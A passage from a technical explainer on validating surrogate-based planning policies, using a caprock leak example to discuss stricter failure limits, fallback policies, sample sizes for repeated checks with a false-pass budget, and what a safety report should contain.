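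The operator can also give the planner a stricter limit on the probability of failure. In the caprock example, the policy with one test fails with probability 0.1% in the surrogate and 1% in the full model, so lowering the planner's limit to 0.05% rules it out. A policy that runs two independent tests and injects only if neither detects a leak fails with probability 0.001% in the surrogate and 0.1% in the full model. A stricter limit works here because the surrogate underestimates the risk but doesn't rule it out. If the surrogate assigned missed leaks a probability of zero, no limit would make the planner add a second test.

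If neither approach works, the operator can fall back on a policy with known performance, such as walking away or continuing with the current procedure. Chow and colleagues build this choice into the procedure described earlier. They also offer a version that plans for the worst model within the error bounds. It needs more computation, but it accepts a new policy whenever the simpler version does, and sometimes when that version would not. Both versions assume that the state is fully observable.

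A revised policy needs to be checked on new runs, because a policy retrained on the failed runs may pass them only by having learned those particular cases. Even with new runs, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten policies each fail with probability 1% and each gets its own check of 299 runs, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

The operator can keep the total chance of a false pass within 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and halving the allowance for each further attempt. With a 1% limit and no failures allowed, the first attempt needs 368 runs and the second 437. Each further attempt needs about 69 more runs than the one before.

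### What a safety report should state

A reader of the report should be able to repeat the check and see which claims depend on the surrogate. The table gives possible entries for the caprock example, in which the policy with one test failed the first check and the policy with two tests passed the second:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Two tests, then injection only if both are quiet; frozen before the check |
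| Failure and limit | Injection into a leaky reservoir; at most 1%, measured from the initial belief |
| Starting states | 10% leaky, with the source of this estimate |
| Use of the surrogate | Lookahead only; the full model updates the belief |
| Result on the full simulator | 437 runs, no failures; upper limit of 1% at 98.75% confidence |
| Earlier attempts | One policy, 368 runs, four failures |
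| Crashed or excluded runs | None |
| Untested assumptions | The prior, the detection rate, and independent errors in the two tests |
| Changes that require a new check | A new sensor, a retrained network or a different search time |

If the operator used paired runs, the report should also give how many runs failed in both models and how many failed in each model alone, because the corrected rate alone doesn't show how few disagreements it depends on. For importance sampling, the report should state the sampling density and the largest weights, because an estimate that depends on two or three heavily weighted runs is much less certain than the number of runs suggests.
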